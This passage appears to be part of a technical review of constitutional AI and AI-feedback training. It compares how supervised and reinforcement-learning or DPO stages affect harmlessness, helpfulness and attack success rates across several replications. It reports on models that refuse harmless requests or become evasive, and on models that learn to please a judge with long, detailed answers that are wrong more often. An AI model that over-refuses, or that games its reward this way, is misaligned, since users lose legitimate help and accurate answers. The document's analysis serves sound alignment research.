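The supervised model failed too few prompts for DPO to show a statistically significant improvement in any single condition. It failed five with the jailbreak alone, so even a perfect score after DPO would have given a p-value of 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold. With both the jailbreak and the safety instruction, it failed three, so the lowest possible p-value was 25%.

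The DPO pairs also added little new training signal about harm. Hugging Face treated the revised answer in each pair as the winner and the original as the loser, without a judge comparing them. The supervised stage had already trained the model to write like the revisions. If, say, 3% of its replies to plain red-team prompts still resembled the originals, DPO could improve the result by at most three percentage points by eliminating them. Hugging Face's pairs mostly set a refusal against a harmful answer, whereas the judge in Anthropic's RL stage compared two answers from SL-CAI and could score a good refusal above a mediocre one.

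Moodley and Kapros, in *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, call this use of one generated dataset for both stages a "handy cheat" because it avoids a second round of compute-intensive text generation. They reran the recipe on SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, as a one-month course project. Each stage took a little over an hour on a single graphics processor, but their post doesn't include an evaluation. Their settings show that the recipe also mixes general preference data into the DPO stage, so that stage does teach the model something new, but mostly about helpfulness.

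### A sarcastic variant in which the stages differed

Hugging Face's team also rewrote two of the editing requests so that the revisions would mock harmful requests in the style of Grok, xAI's chatbot. This time, the DPO model avoided undesirable content more often than the supervised model, on 10, 10, 9 and 10 prompts in the same four conditions, compared with 9, 10, 7 and 8. That is five more answers out of forty, but all four conditions used the same ten prompts, so this difference too could be chance.

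Hugging Face recommends the supervised model, even though the DPO version scored higher. In further testing, the team found the DPO version over-trained and too snarky. Over-trained RL-CAI models similarly overused stock reassurances. In both cases, the preferred answers had a recognisable style, and training for too long exaggerated it.

The sarcastic data also shows a drawback of leaving out the judge. In one example, a user asks whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store. The revised answer calls would-be thieves stupid, then recommends night, when fewer people are around. Training would treat this revision as a good answer whichever half of the data it was in. A judge comparing it with a plain refusal might have caught the mistake.

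### Llama 3-8B became safer, but its final model looped

*Constitution or Collapse?*, by Xue Zhang of Stanford University, follows Anthropic's second stage more closely. Zhang first taught Llama 3-8B to follow instructions, then had it answer red-team prompts and revise its own answers. Zhang used about 10,000 of the final revisions as targets for the supervised stage. The resulting model answered each harmful question twice, and GPT-4o chose the better answer using one of Anthropic's principles. Zhang dropped the cases where GPT-4o couldn't decide, about 3% of the total, and used the remaining 5,000 pairs for DPO.

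On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%. The average MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46.

The figures of 71% and 6.05 belong to the instruction-tuned model that Zhang started from, before any constitutional training. If $s$ is the attack success rate after the supervised constitutional stage, the improvement splits into

$$71-42=(71-s)+(s-42)$$

where the first bracket is the supervised stage's share and the second is DPO's. Zhang doesn't report $s$. If it was 45%, the supervised stage did nearly all the work, and if it was 68%, DPO did. It could even have been below 42%, in which case DPO made the model less safe. The loss of helpfulness can't be divided between the stages either.

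Zhang suggests that the model became less helpful because it declined some toxic questions. This can't explain much of the drop on MT-Bench, which covers ordinary tasks such as writing, maths and coding. Most of the drop came in the second part of each question, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a fall from 6.84 to 6.63 in the first part.

A more likely cause is that the final model often got stuck repeating itself at the end of its answers. In one example it thanked the user, offered further help and wished them a great day, then kept repeating slight variations of this. A looping first answer stays in the conversation and may encourage more looping in the next one, which would fit the larger drop in the second part, though Zhang didn't test this.

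### The looping probably began in the supervised data

Zhang found that many of the final revisions in the training data contained long runs of repeated emojis, and concluded that the model had learned to repeat emojis and extended this to whole sentences. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on inspecting the data. Zhang didn't train a second model without the emojis in that study, or say whether the model was already looping before DPO.

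DPO was unlikely to fix the looping. Both answers in each pair came from the supervised model, so if both ended in a loop, choosing between them couldn't discourage it. The judge's principles also concerned harm, not repetition. GPT-4o's choice of an evasive apology in the bank-robbery example shows that judging by harm can miss other faults.

Zhang argues that an 8-billion-parameter model is too small to improve itself, and that self-improvement is an "emergent property", meaning an ability that appears only in larger models. Testing one small model can't establish this, and Hugging Face's team reported no looping in models of about the same size. The team had written worked examples to stop revisions from opening with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", and had mixed in a large amount of UltraChat to keep the revisions from damaging the model's helpfulness. Zhang describes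 no such mixing in the constitutional fine-tuning, although Anthropic's recipe included it.

The model's family matters too. Chacón Menke and Tan tested self-critique in four small models, and the two that improved most were both based on Llama. One of these, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before answering, removed all the harmful content in several categories. It was also the only one of the four that consistently turned blunt rejections into polite, explained refusals. They didn't train on the revisions, so their experiment doesn't show how these differences would affect DPO or reinforcement learning. But two teams using the same recipe on models of the same size from different families could end up with very different supervised data.

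### Cleaner data, but only training curves

In a 2026 Stanford course project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang tried removing the repetition. Zhang had GPT-4o-mini delete looping sentences, emojis, stray foreign text and cut-off endings from about 22,000 answers, and told it not to add content or make any answer more or less willing to help. Zhang cleaned the revisions before the supervised stage. The supervised model could still produce some repetition, so Zhang also cleaned both answers in each pair before GPT-4o compared them.

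Both stages then trained smoothly. The supervised loss fell from about 2.06 to 1.73. DPO used 9,844 pairs, about twice as many as before. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer had the higher DPO score rose from 31.6% to 67.6%, and the average gap between the two scores rose from 0.020 to 0.377.

The low starting share doesn't mean that the model began with the wrong preferences. DPO scores only count changes since training began, so at the start every pair is a tie. If the software counts ties as errors, the share starts below 50% whatever the model prefers. The final gap is more informative. With $\beta=0.1$, it means that the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one rose, in a typical pair, by a factor of about

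$$e^{0.377/0.1}\approx 43$$

DPO therefore changed the model's probabilities considerably. But these figures can't show whether the model stopped looping, became safer or recovered its helpfulness. Zhang notes that the new curves match the healthy part of the curves from the earlier run, which produced a model that looped.

Zhang prepared tests of helpfulness, attack success and repetition for both the supervised and the DPO model but didn't report any results. Both models are public, so anyone could run these tests without training anything. Running them would give a separate score for the supervised stage, which *Constitution or Collapse?* lacks.

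*Constitutional AI from Base Models*, an experiment on a personal blog, shows that training curves can be misleading. Its author fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B on six human-written answers, then applied DPO to 42 pairs of revised and original answers, and repeated this with ten random seeds. During DPO, the model learned to rank 80% to 100% of the pairs correctly, but the attack success rate on 24 jailbreak prompts only fell from 88.75% to 87.92%, a difference of two answers in 240 over all ten runs. Helpfulness also barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.90 out of 5.

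The author concludes in the blog post that at this scale "SFT does the heavy lifting", but neither stage made the model safe. The supervised phase contained no critiques or revisions, and the resulting model still failed almost nine in ten jailbreak prompts. The experiment only shows that 42 pairs weren't enough. Earlier runs, done before several bugs were fixed, had seemed to cut attack success by about half, but the improvement ranged from 4% to 71% between runs, so the result of any single run would have been unreliable.

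### What DPO leaves out of the RL stage

Even a large, careful test of these models would measure the value of DPO rather than that of Anthropic's RL stage. Zhang's first replication used 5,000 pairs, while Anthropic trained RL-CAI's preference model on more than 60 times as many. The replication also lacked the human helpfulness comparisons that probably kept RL-CAI from becoming evasive.

DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers, which matters most for faults like looping. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, so if it starts to loop, a preference model that gives repetitive answers low scores will discourage it. But online training also gives the model more opportunity to find answers that a flawed preference model overrates. Whether online training is better for a small model depends partly on the quality of the preference model, and none of the DPO replications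 needed to build one.

Zhang also departed from Anthropic's method by using GPT-4o as the judge, while Anthropic used a model of the same generation as the assistant. GPT-4o was far more capable than Llama 3-8B, so its verdicts could add knowledge that the smaller model lacked. A large gain from DPO in Zhang's set-up could therefore come from the stronger judge, and wouldn't show that a model can improve through its own feedback.

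Other researchers have used the constitutional method mainly as a baseline for their own methods. Bell and colleagues, whose own method trains models to criticise and revise before answering, also trained Olmo-3-7B on constitutional data with one round of critique and revision. They mention reward modelling and reinforcement learning, but their published settings are for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. A judge preferred the critique-trained version of Olmo to the constitutional one in 59% to 79% of comparisons, depending on the subject and on whether the constitutional model also received the principles in its prompt. They tested only the finished constitutional model, so the comparison can't show which stage held it back.

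### Online reinforcement learning after a supervised stage

Bell and colleagues' main method uses online reinforcement learning, although it isn't a replication of constitutional AI. They tested one model, Tulu-3-8B, after each phase. Their algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt (four here), a judge helps score them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. Unlike PPO, GRPO doesn't need a second network to estimate how good an answer is likely to be.

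The researchers compared each version with the untrained Tulu, prompted either with the principles alone or with the principles and instructions to criticise and revise. They also repeated the RL phase with the untrained Tulu as the training judge instead of a stronger GPT model.

| Trained version of Tulu-3-8B | Win rate against principles alone | Win rate against prompted revision |
|---|---:|---:|
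| Supervised phase only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| Followed by RL, untrained Tulu as judge | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| Followed by RL, stronger judge | 94.7% | 86.9% |

Reinforcement learning with the weaker judge raised the win rate against prompted revision from 64.4% to 79.7%, a gain of about 135 Elo points. Using the stronger judge added roughly another 90 points. RL can improve substantially on imitation at this model size, even when the judge is no better than the model was before training. Some of the larger gain may have come from the stronger judge's knowledge.

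RL might not add as much to constitutional AI. The supervised phase mainly taught Tulu the format of drafting, criticising and revising, and left most of the quality improvement to the RL phase. A supervised phase designed to produce the best possible answers might leave less for RL to do. The finished model also wrote longer answers, although Bell and colleagues found that its win rate held up when they compared only answers that were shorter than those from prompted revision.

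Win rates for following principles are also a poor measure of harm. Bell and colleagues tested attack success on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. With no principles in the prompt, the rate was 7.5% both before training and after both phases, even though the model had become much better at following the principles it received.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, come closer to measuring harmlessness at each stage. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution. They first trained it on generated documents about the constitution, then trained it to imitate answers it had written with the constitution in its prompt. Finally, they ran 60 steps of GRPO, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewarding answers that followed the constitution. They tested the model on harmful requests disguised as maths problems.

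Before training, the model gave harmful answers to about 8% of these requests. The rate fell below 2% after the supervised stage and stayed below 2% after RL. That left RL little room to improve, so we can't tell from this test whether it would have helped a model with more harmful behaviour left to remove. Hugging Face's perfect scores had the same problem, but here we can at least see that the supervised stage produced most of the reduction.

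Reinforcement learning also seems to have undone an improvement in honesty. The model lied less often on a test of factual honesty after the documents and the supervised stage, but after RL it lied almost as often as it had originally. This happened even though the constitution included a rule about honesty and the judge rewarded obedience to it. Khursheed and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

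*QA-LIGN* (2025) turns the constitution into a checklist. Each answer is scored separately on different principles, so developers can see which principle it violated and change the weights. Bell and colleagues describe the training as supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. *QA-LIGN* reports lower attack success rates and fewer refusals of harmless requests than its baselines, and attributes these results to the more detailed rewards. This is evidence that the reward is better, but fairly estimating the value of the RL stage would also require a comparison with the supervised model.

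### Imitation after preference training

A second stage can help without using reinforcement learning or even preferences. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used constitutions of about ten first-person statements to train three open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to adopt each of 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving or concerned with the good of humanity. They reversed the usual order by starting with DPO. A larger model with the constitution in its prompt wrote the preferred answers, and the small model wrote the rejected ones without the constitution.

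In the next stage, each model wrote about its own character and held long conversations with itself. Maiya and colleagues used 12,000 of these texts for supervised fine-tuning. To test the result, they let the original model answer a question, asked the trained model to continue, and used a classifier to identify the persona. The classifier's F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right.

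| Model | After DPO | After DPO and imitation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

An AI judge also found that the final models, which had imitation training after DPO, gave more coherent answers than the DPO-only models in at least 75% of comparisons. The improvement may come from the new data, the extra training or the order of the stages, which Maiya and colleagues didn't test separately. The same caution applies to the gain from SL-CAI to RL-CAI.

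Maiya and colleagues tested personality rather than harmlessness, but personality can change how a model refuses. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama simply refuses to help. The caring version gently suggests healthier approaches, and the protective version recommends seeing a healthcare professional. The researchers mention replacing DPO with reinforcement learning as a possible next step.

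### What each experiment can say about the RL stage

| Work and model | Second stage | Results for both stages? | What it can say | What it can't say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Mistral 7B | DPO, revision against original | Yes | Constitutional data helped, and DPO showed no gain on ten prompts | Whether a larger test or a judge would reveal a gain |
| Moodley and Kapros, SmolLM2 1.7B | DPO, same recipe | No results | The recipe runs on one graphics processor | Whether either stage helped |
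| *Constitution or Collapse?*, Llama 3-8B | DPO with GPT-4o as judge | No | The whole recipe cut attack success but hurt helpfulness | How much each stage contributed |
| Zhang, Llama 3-8B with cleaned data | DPO with GPT-4o as judge | Training curves only | Both stages trained smoothly | Whether the model became safer or stopped looping |
| *Constitutional AI from Base Models*, Llama-3.2-3B | DPO on 42 pairs | Yes, but without revisions in the first | So few pairs made no measurable difference | Whether DPO helps after a real constitutional supervised stage |
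| Bell and colleagues, Tulu-3-8B | Online RL (GRPO) | Yes | RL greatly improved adherence to principles | Whether RL reduces harmful answers |
| Khursheed and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | Online RL (GRPO) | Yes | Harmful answers were already rare before RL | Whether RL helps when more harm remains |
| Maiya and colleagues, three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | Imitation, after DPO | Yes | A second stage can help without RL | What RL adds to harmlessness |

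## Human-rated studies of AI feedback against a supervised baseline

None of the open replications had people rate the model after each stage, but researchers at Google did. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared a supervised model with two versions trained further with reinforcement learning, one using human labels and the other using AI labels, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The paper first appeared in 2023 and used only PaLM 2 models, which Google has since replaced.

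### From 64% harmless to 88%

The assistant was a version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small that Google had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2 Large. Lee and colleagues took pairs of answers from Anthropic's April 2022 human-feedback data, with over 40,000 training pairs each for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained one preference model on the crowdworkers' original choices and another on the judge's choices for the same pairs.

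The researchers gave the judge no constitution. For harmlessness, they prompted it to pick the more harmful of two responses and included two solved examples, one about embezzlement and one about ransomware. The order of two responses often affects which one a language model picks, so they showed the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the two results.

The researchers used REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO. It makes an answer more likely if the answer scores higher than a second network's estimate of the assistant's usual score on that prompt. The researchers trained separate assistants for helpfulness and harmlessness.

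Raters ranked the assistants' answers to the same prompt by helpfulness. For harmlessness, they judged each answer separately as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe and therefore hard to rank.

| Version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small | Harmless answers | Harmless, adjusted for length | Helpfulness win rate against baseline | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
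| Supervised baseline | 64% | 64% | | |
| RL with human labels | 76% | 78% | 64% | 61% |
| RL with AI labels | 88% | 91% | 63% | 61% |

Reinforcement learning with AI labels cut the share of harmful answers from 36% to 12%, while human labels cut it to 24%. The two kinds of label did about equally well on helpfulness. A win rate of 63% corresponds to about 92 Elo points, roughly half the gap between InstructGPT and OpenAI's imitation-only model.

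### Sample size, significance and length

Across all their tasks, which also included summarising Reddit posts, Lee and colleagues collected ratings of several models' answers to each of about 2,000 prompts. Three people rated each answer, giving about 18,000 ratings. The raters agreed reasonably well, with a Kendall's W of 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The paper doesn't divide the 2,000 prompts by task, but the harmlessness result would survive even a small share. With only 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference between 64% and 88% would be about

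$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64\times0.36+0.88\times0.12}{100}}\approx 0.058$$

or 6 points, against a gain of 24. The researchers' own paired t-tests found that the assistant trained on AI labels was significantly more harmless than both the baseline and the assistant trained on human labels. On helpfulness, the AI-label version won 52% of direct comparisons with the human-label version, which isn't significantly different from a tie.

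Reinforcement learning tends to make answers longer, and people may prefer longer answers regardless of content. For helpfulness, Lee and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer wins from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then using it to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. The AI-label win rate fell only from 63% to 61%. For harmlessness, they estimated each model's harmless rate at the baseline's average length, and both RL models did slightly better than before the correction. They call the method imperfect because it depends on how well the regression captures the effect of length on raters.

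The choice of final models may have slightly favoured reinforcement learning. For each RL run, the researchers took four high-scoring checkpoints, used a language model to estimate how often each beat the baseline, and read about a dozen examples before choosing a checkpoint, whereas the baseline was a single fixed model. This difference could hardly account for a 24-point gain, but it might account for some of the smaller gains in helpfulness.

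It is harder to explain why the AI labels produced the more harmless assistant, since the preference model trained on them agreed with people slightly less often on held-out human comparisons about harm (69.7% of the time, against 72.1% for the model trained on human labels). The crowdworkers of 2022 and Google's raters may have had different ideas of harm, in which case a preference model that agreed more with the crowdworkers would not necessarily produce an assistant that the raters found more harmless. Lee and colleagues conclude more generally that a preference model's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful it will be in training.

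### A model that learned from its own scores

In direct RLAIF, the judge scores the assistant's answers during the training run, and there is no preference model. The judge reads one answer, with instructions to rate it from 1 to 10. The program takes the probability that the judge assigns to each possible rating, rescales the ten probabilities to sum to one, and computes the average:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

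If the judge assigns 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the score is 7.4. The program then rescales the scores to between −1 and 1 and uses them as the reward.

A judge that scores each new answer directly avoids a problem that affects RL-CAI, where the preference model's scores become less reliable as the assistant changes. The judge can still have faults that the assistant learns to exploit, and it has to run throughout training.

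For helpfulness, Lee and colleagues used exactly the same model, the instruction-tuned PaLM 2 Extra-Small, as both the judge and the starting assistant. The trained assistant beat the original in 66% of human comparisons, so a model can improve by reinforcement learning on its own judgments.

The paper gives no length-adjusted figure for the 66%. Adjusting for length reduced direct RLAIF's win rate on summaries from 74% to 65%, so some of the helpfulness gain could also come from longer answers. More importantly for constitutional AI, the researchers didn't test direct RLAIF on harmlessness. Their large harmlessness gain came from a judge far bigger than the assistant, and a model that can improve its own helpfulness may not be able to make itself less harmful.

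### The baseline had never imitated safe answers

Google's baseline was a general instruction-tuned model that had not been fine-tuned on critiqued and revised answers, and more than a third of its answers were harmful. SL-CAI would have been a stronger baseline, since crowdworkers found it less harmful than the model that generated its training answers. Fine-tuning on example answers alone might have produced some of the 24-point gain, especially if PaLM 2 Large had written the examples instead of only judging answers.

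The harmless rate also does not measure how the assistant refuses, and the paper reports no helpfulness score for the assistant trained on harmlessness. Some of that assistant's gain in harmless rate may therefore have come from evasive refusals.

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, came closer to a fair test by training LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, in two ways from similar material. They had a pretrained model answer red-team prompts with a short added cue, such as "(ethical response)". In the supervised version, LLaMA-7B learned to imitate these answers. In the RL version, the pretrained model also answered with the opposite cue, such as "(unethical response)". They trained a preference model on these pairs, with the ethical answer labeled as better, and then used PPO to train LLaMA-7B against that model's scores.

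Like SL-CAI, the supervised version trains the assistant on answers written with extra guidance, but it doesn't use drafts or critiques. The RL version uses the cues instead of an AI judge, because they already determine which answer is preferred.

People compared 200 pairs of answers on an eight-point scale. Yang and colleagues converted the ratings so that the two scores in each pair add up to 9, which means a score of 4.5 is a tie.

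| Model that wrote the training answers | Harmlessness, RL against imitation | Helpfulness on the same prompts, RL against imitation |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-7B | 4.51 to 4.49 | 4.69 to 4.31 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.80 to 4.20 | 4.88 to 4.12 |

Human raters detected no harmlessness gain from reinforcement learning with data from the smaller model, and a modest one with data from the larger model. GPT-4, judging 1,000 pairs, favoured reinforcement learning much more strongly. It preferred those answers on harmlessness 69.7% of the time with the smaller model's data and 64.5% with the larger model's. This disagreement is a reason for caution about the many studies that use only an AI judge. The RL version started from the pretrained model, so this experiment compares reinforcement learning with imitation and can't show what reinforcement learning adds after imitation.

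### When the judge is too weak

Yang and colleagues also rebuilt constitutional AI's second stage, giving the judge Anthropic's 16 principles but no worked examples. When people compared the result with the cue-based RL version on harmlessness, it lost 3.38 to 5.62 with LLaMA-7B as the judge and, more narrowly, 4.29 to 4.71 with LLaMA-30B.

The judge-based version and imitation were not compared directly, but we can roughly estimate the result if preferences add up along one scale. At 7B, the cue-based version tied with imitation and beat the judge-based version by a wide margin, so imitation would probably have beaten the judge-based version easily. At 30B, the cue-based version beat both by similar margins, so the two would probably have been about equal.

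The judges' labels explain much of this result. On human comparisons about harm, the preference model trained on the 7B judge's labels agreed with people 35.6% of the time, and the one trained on the 30B judge's labels 45.7%, both below the 50% expected by chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that small pretrained models sometimes pick the worse answer because the question contains the word "harmful".

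Adding Anthropic's worked examples raised the 30B figure to 57.0%, but it also made the assistant evasive. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, the assistant apologised and said it wasn't sure how it could help. It gave nearly the same reply to a user who wanted bolt cutters for breaking into a shed. GPT-4 still preferred its answers on harmlessness to those of the cue-based version, 57.9% to 42.1%. The researchers think the examples, which were all about harm, outweighed the principles' references to helpfulness, and they suggest training explicitly on helpfulness too, as Anthropic did in 2022 with human comparisons.

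### OpenAI's test with either stage left out

The most informative study of the two stages comes from OpenAI, although it used detailed rules instead of a constitution. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) objected that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves too much to the judge's discretion. They broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's morals". A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer.

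The reward for answer $c$ to prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is a grade and $w_i$ is its weight. Most grades are the probabilities of single statements, and a few combine several statements into a class such as "ideal". To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. For each pair in which $c_a$ should beat $c_b$, they minimised

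$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. With only about 20 weights for each type of response, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled just 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

The ideal answers also served as targets for supervised fine-tuning, so the supervised and RL stages taught the same policy. The researchers tried leaving out each stage. The results below come from automatic grading of their medium-sized models on 1,338 prompts. The paper's appendix swaps the headings of the two middle columns, but only the order used here fits the paper's text and other results.

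| Safety examples in the supervised stage | Training after it | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | Firm refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No | None | 71.1% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Yes | None | 89.7% | 90.0% | 56.2% |
| Yes | RL without rule-based rewards | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| No | RL with rule-based rewards | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
| Yes | RL with rule-based rewards | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

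Imitation alone improved safety, raising the share of acceptable answers by about 19 points, and reinforcement learning with the rules added another 5. Reinforcement learning also improved the style of refusals by 20 points and reduced over-refusal by 3.7 points, though the latter gain is only about twice its standard error. The same large models supplied both the examples and the grades, so a stronger judge probably doesn't explain the extra gain.

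Without the supervised safety examples, the RL model was as safe as the full version, within the margin of error, but it refused more harmless requests and its refusals were worse. In this experiment, the supervised stage mainly improved the final model's judgment about when and how to refuse.

In the third row, the supervised model refused in the ideal style 56% of the time, but it never did so after reinforcement learning with a reward that ignored style. Its safety score barely changed. Adding reinforcement learning only to improve helpfulness can therefore erase behavior the model learned by imitation, if the reward doesn't support that behavior.

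### Different ideals of refusal

OpenAI's ideal refusal of a seriously harmful request is a short apology and a statement that the assistant can't help, which is the kind of reply constitutional AI was meant to eliminate. When a user asked how to create a bomb, Mu and colleagues marked "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request" as ideal, and a reply that explained the danger and offered other help as a "bad judgy refusal". They wanted a longer, sympathetic answer only for sensitive subjects such as self-harm.

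The style column therefore shows that reinforcement learning can strongly change how a model refuses, in whichever direction the developers reward, but not that it reduces evasiveness.

The choice of labels mattered just as much for over-refusal. In a parallel version, Mu and colleagues replaced the rules with human safety labels. The medium-sized model answered 88.7% of harmless requests after imitation but only 75.3% after reinforcement learning, while its safety score rose from 90.9% to 99.3%. In an earlier attempt, the model refused every harmless request in the test because the comparisons were imbalanced. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the preference model had few examples from which to learn to score refusals below helpful answers. The human safety data made up just 1% of the preference model's training set.

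Researchers on the team also rated OpenAI's finished large models on 353 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Large model after RL | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

These ratings support the claim that the rules gave the best balance. But people did not rate the supervised models, so the figures for individual stages come from the automatic grader, which used the same yes-or-no statements as the training reward. The researchers reduced this overlap by testing on new prompts and leaving out the fitted weights. Even so, a consistent grader error could have raised both the reward and the test score.

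### Better liked but less often right

AI feedback can also make an assistant worse at ordinary tasks while raters like its answers more. Li, Xiao and colleagues found this in *HRLAIF* (2024), a Tencent study of a model based on Llama 2 13B. The model's supervised stage used cleaned-up answers from GPT models. The team then used PPO to train it on ChatGPT's comparisons of answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

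About 20 annotators, who didn't know which model wrote which answer, rated answers to 240 Chinese prompts from 12 categories. They chose the answer they preferred and separately judged whether each answer met the basic requirements of being honest, harmless and useful.

| Model | Satisfactory answers | Preference win rate against supervised model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised model | 62.92% | |
| Basic AI feedback | 58.33% | 58.13% |
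| Hybrid AI feedback | 65.00% | 56.87% |

With basic AI feedback, the model won more comparisons, but its share of satisfactory answers was 4.58 percentage points lower. This happened because the judge, ChatGPT, tended to reward detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were correct. It agreed with people on 78% of comparisons about open questions, but on only 56% in maths and 48% in multiple-choice questions. The model learned to write longer explanations, which made good answers more attractive but also introduced more errors. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the supervised model gave just that line, while the RL model recited much more of the poem and added an inaccurate commentary.

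The hybrid method checks the final answers to maths and multiple-choice questions against known solutions before the judge compares the reasoning. This raised the judge's accuracy to 80% or more in both categories, and the final satisfaction rate was 2.08 points above the supervised model's.

These changes amount to 11 fewer satisfactory answers out of 240 for the basic method and five more for the hybrid one, so either could be due to chance. The decline under basic feedback is still plausible, because satisfaction fell further at each of three successive checkpoints. The average score on four tests of knowledge, maths and coding also dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, while the hybrid version's average stayed at 47.3.

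Both methods improved harmlessness. On ToxiGen, a set of about 6,500 toxic prompts concerning minority groups, a classifier marked 1.84% of the supervised model's answers as toxic. After 360 training steps, the rate was 0.76% with basic feedback and 0.61% with the hybrid method. Human raters found 90% of the supervised model's answers to safety prompts satisfactory, compared with 95% for basic feedback and 100% for the hybrid method. There were only about 20 such prompts, so each five-point difference represents a single answer.

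The hybrid method also included a step much like constitutional revision. Li and colleagues collected about 1,000 prompts that the supervised model answered harmfully and had the model rewrite those answers. The model then learned from pairs in which the rewrite was preferred to the original, rather than by imitating the rewrites. Without this step, the lowest toxicity rate of any checkpoint rose from 0.31% to 0.61%. Revised answers can therefore be useful in the RL stage too, although the researchers didn't test whether imitating the same rewrites would have worked as well.

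### Safety training in newer models

Results from 2025 and 2026 show similar gains for models that reason before answering. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a Granite model safer in nearly all risk categories than the original model or a version fine-tuned on STAR-1, a set of safety examples with written reasoning. The average improvement in the safety score was just over 0.05. The paper also finds that supervised safety training can damage a model's reasoning, depending on the quality of the examples, which is a reason to prefer reinforcement learning even when both methods produce equally safe models.

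The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained first on supervised safety examples, then with reinforcement learning (RL) on a mixture of harmful, harmless and borderline prompts. The RL rewards were meant to discourage both harmful help and over-refusal. Compared with the supervised model, the RL model refused 8.3% more harmful requests but answered 10.5% fewer harmless ones. These are relative changes, so if the supervised model had refused 80% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones, the RL model would have refused about 87% and answered about 85%.

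A later training step, called MOPD, moved both figures back, by 4.4% and 9.9%. If each change is relative to the step before it, the released model refused about 3.5% more harmful requests than the supervised one and answered about 1.6% fewer harmless ones. MOPD thus removed most of the over-refusal that reinforcement learning had introduced, but also more than half of the gain in safety.

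## When a better supervised teacher can replace the reinforcement-learning stage

In several experiments where AI feedback produced a large gain, the judge was a much better model than the one that wrote the supervised examples. For example, Lee and colleagues' assistant might have gained just as much by copying answers from its far larger judge. Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this possibility in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024).

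### A weak teacher and a strong judge

Sharma and colleagues took their prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They kept about 46,000 single-turn instructions, each with an answer from GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same instructions. Any of the three models could serve as the teacher, and GPT-4 or Claude served as the judge.

For the two-stage method, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on a teacher's answers to 10% of the instructions and used the other 90% for DPO. They chose this split because, in an early test, Llama 7B learned nearly as much from a tenth of the supervised examples as from all of them. They trained the imitation-only models on answers to every instruction, so both methods used the same prompts.

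The researchers measured the results with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the new model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older instruction-tuned GPT-3 model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the new model wins. The same language model, with the same judging instructions, compared answers in both training and the test. This should favour DPO, which trains directly on that judge's preferences.

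AI feedback could add more than 10 points to the win rate when GPT-3.5 was the teacher and a stronger model was the judge. The standard error of a single win rate is under 2 points, so chance can't explain a gain of that size. Llama 7B was the exception and gained much less from GPT-4's feedback.

### The judge as teacher

Sharma and colleagues then had the judge write the supervised examples. Models that only imitated GPT-4 matched or beat those that had imitated GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's preferences. The pattern was the same with Claude's answers. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, adding DPO brought little or no improvement over imitating GPT-4 on all the instructions. With Claude in both roles, Llama 7B did worse after the two-stage method than after imitation alone.

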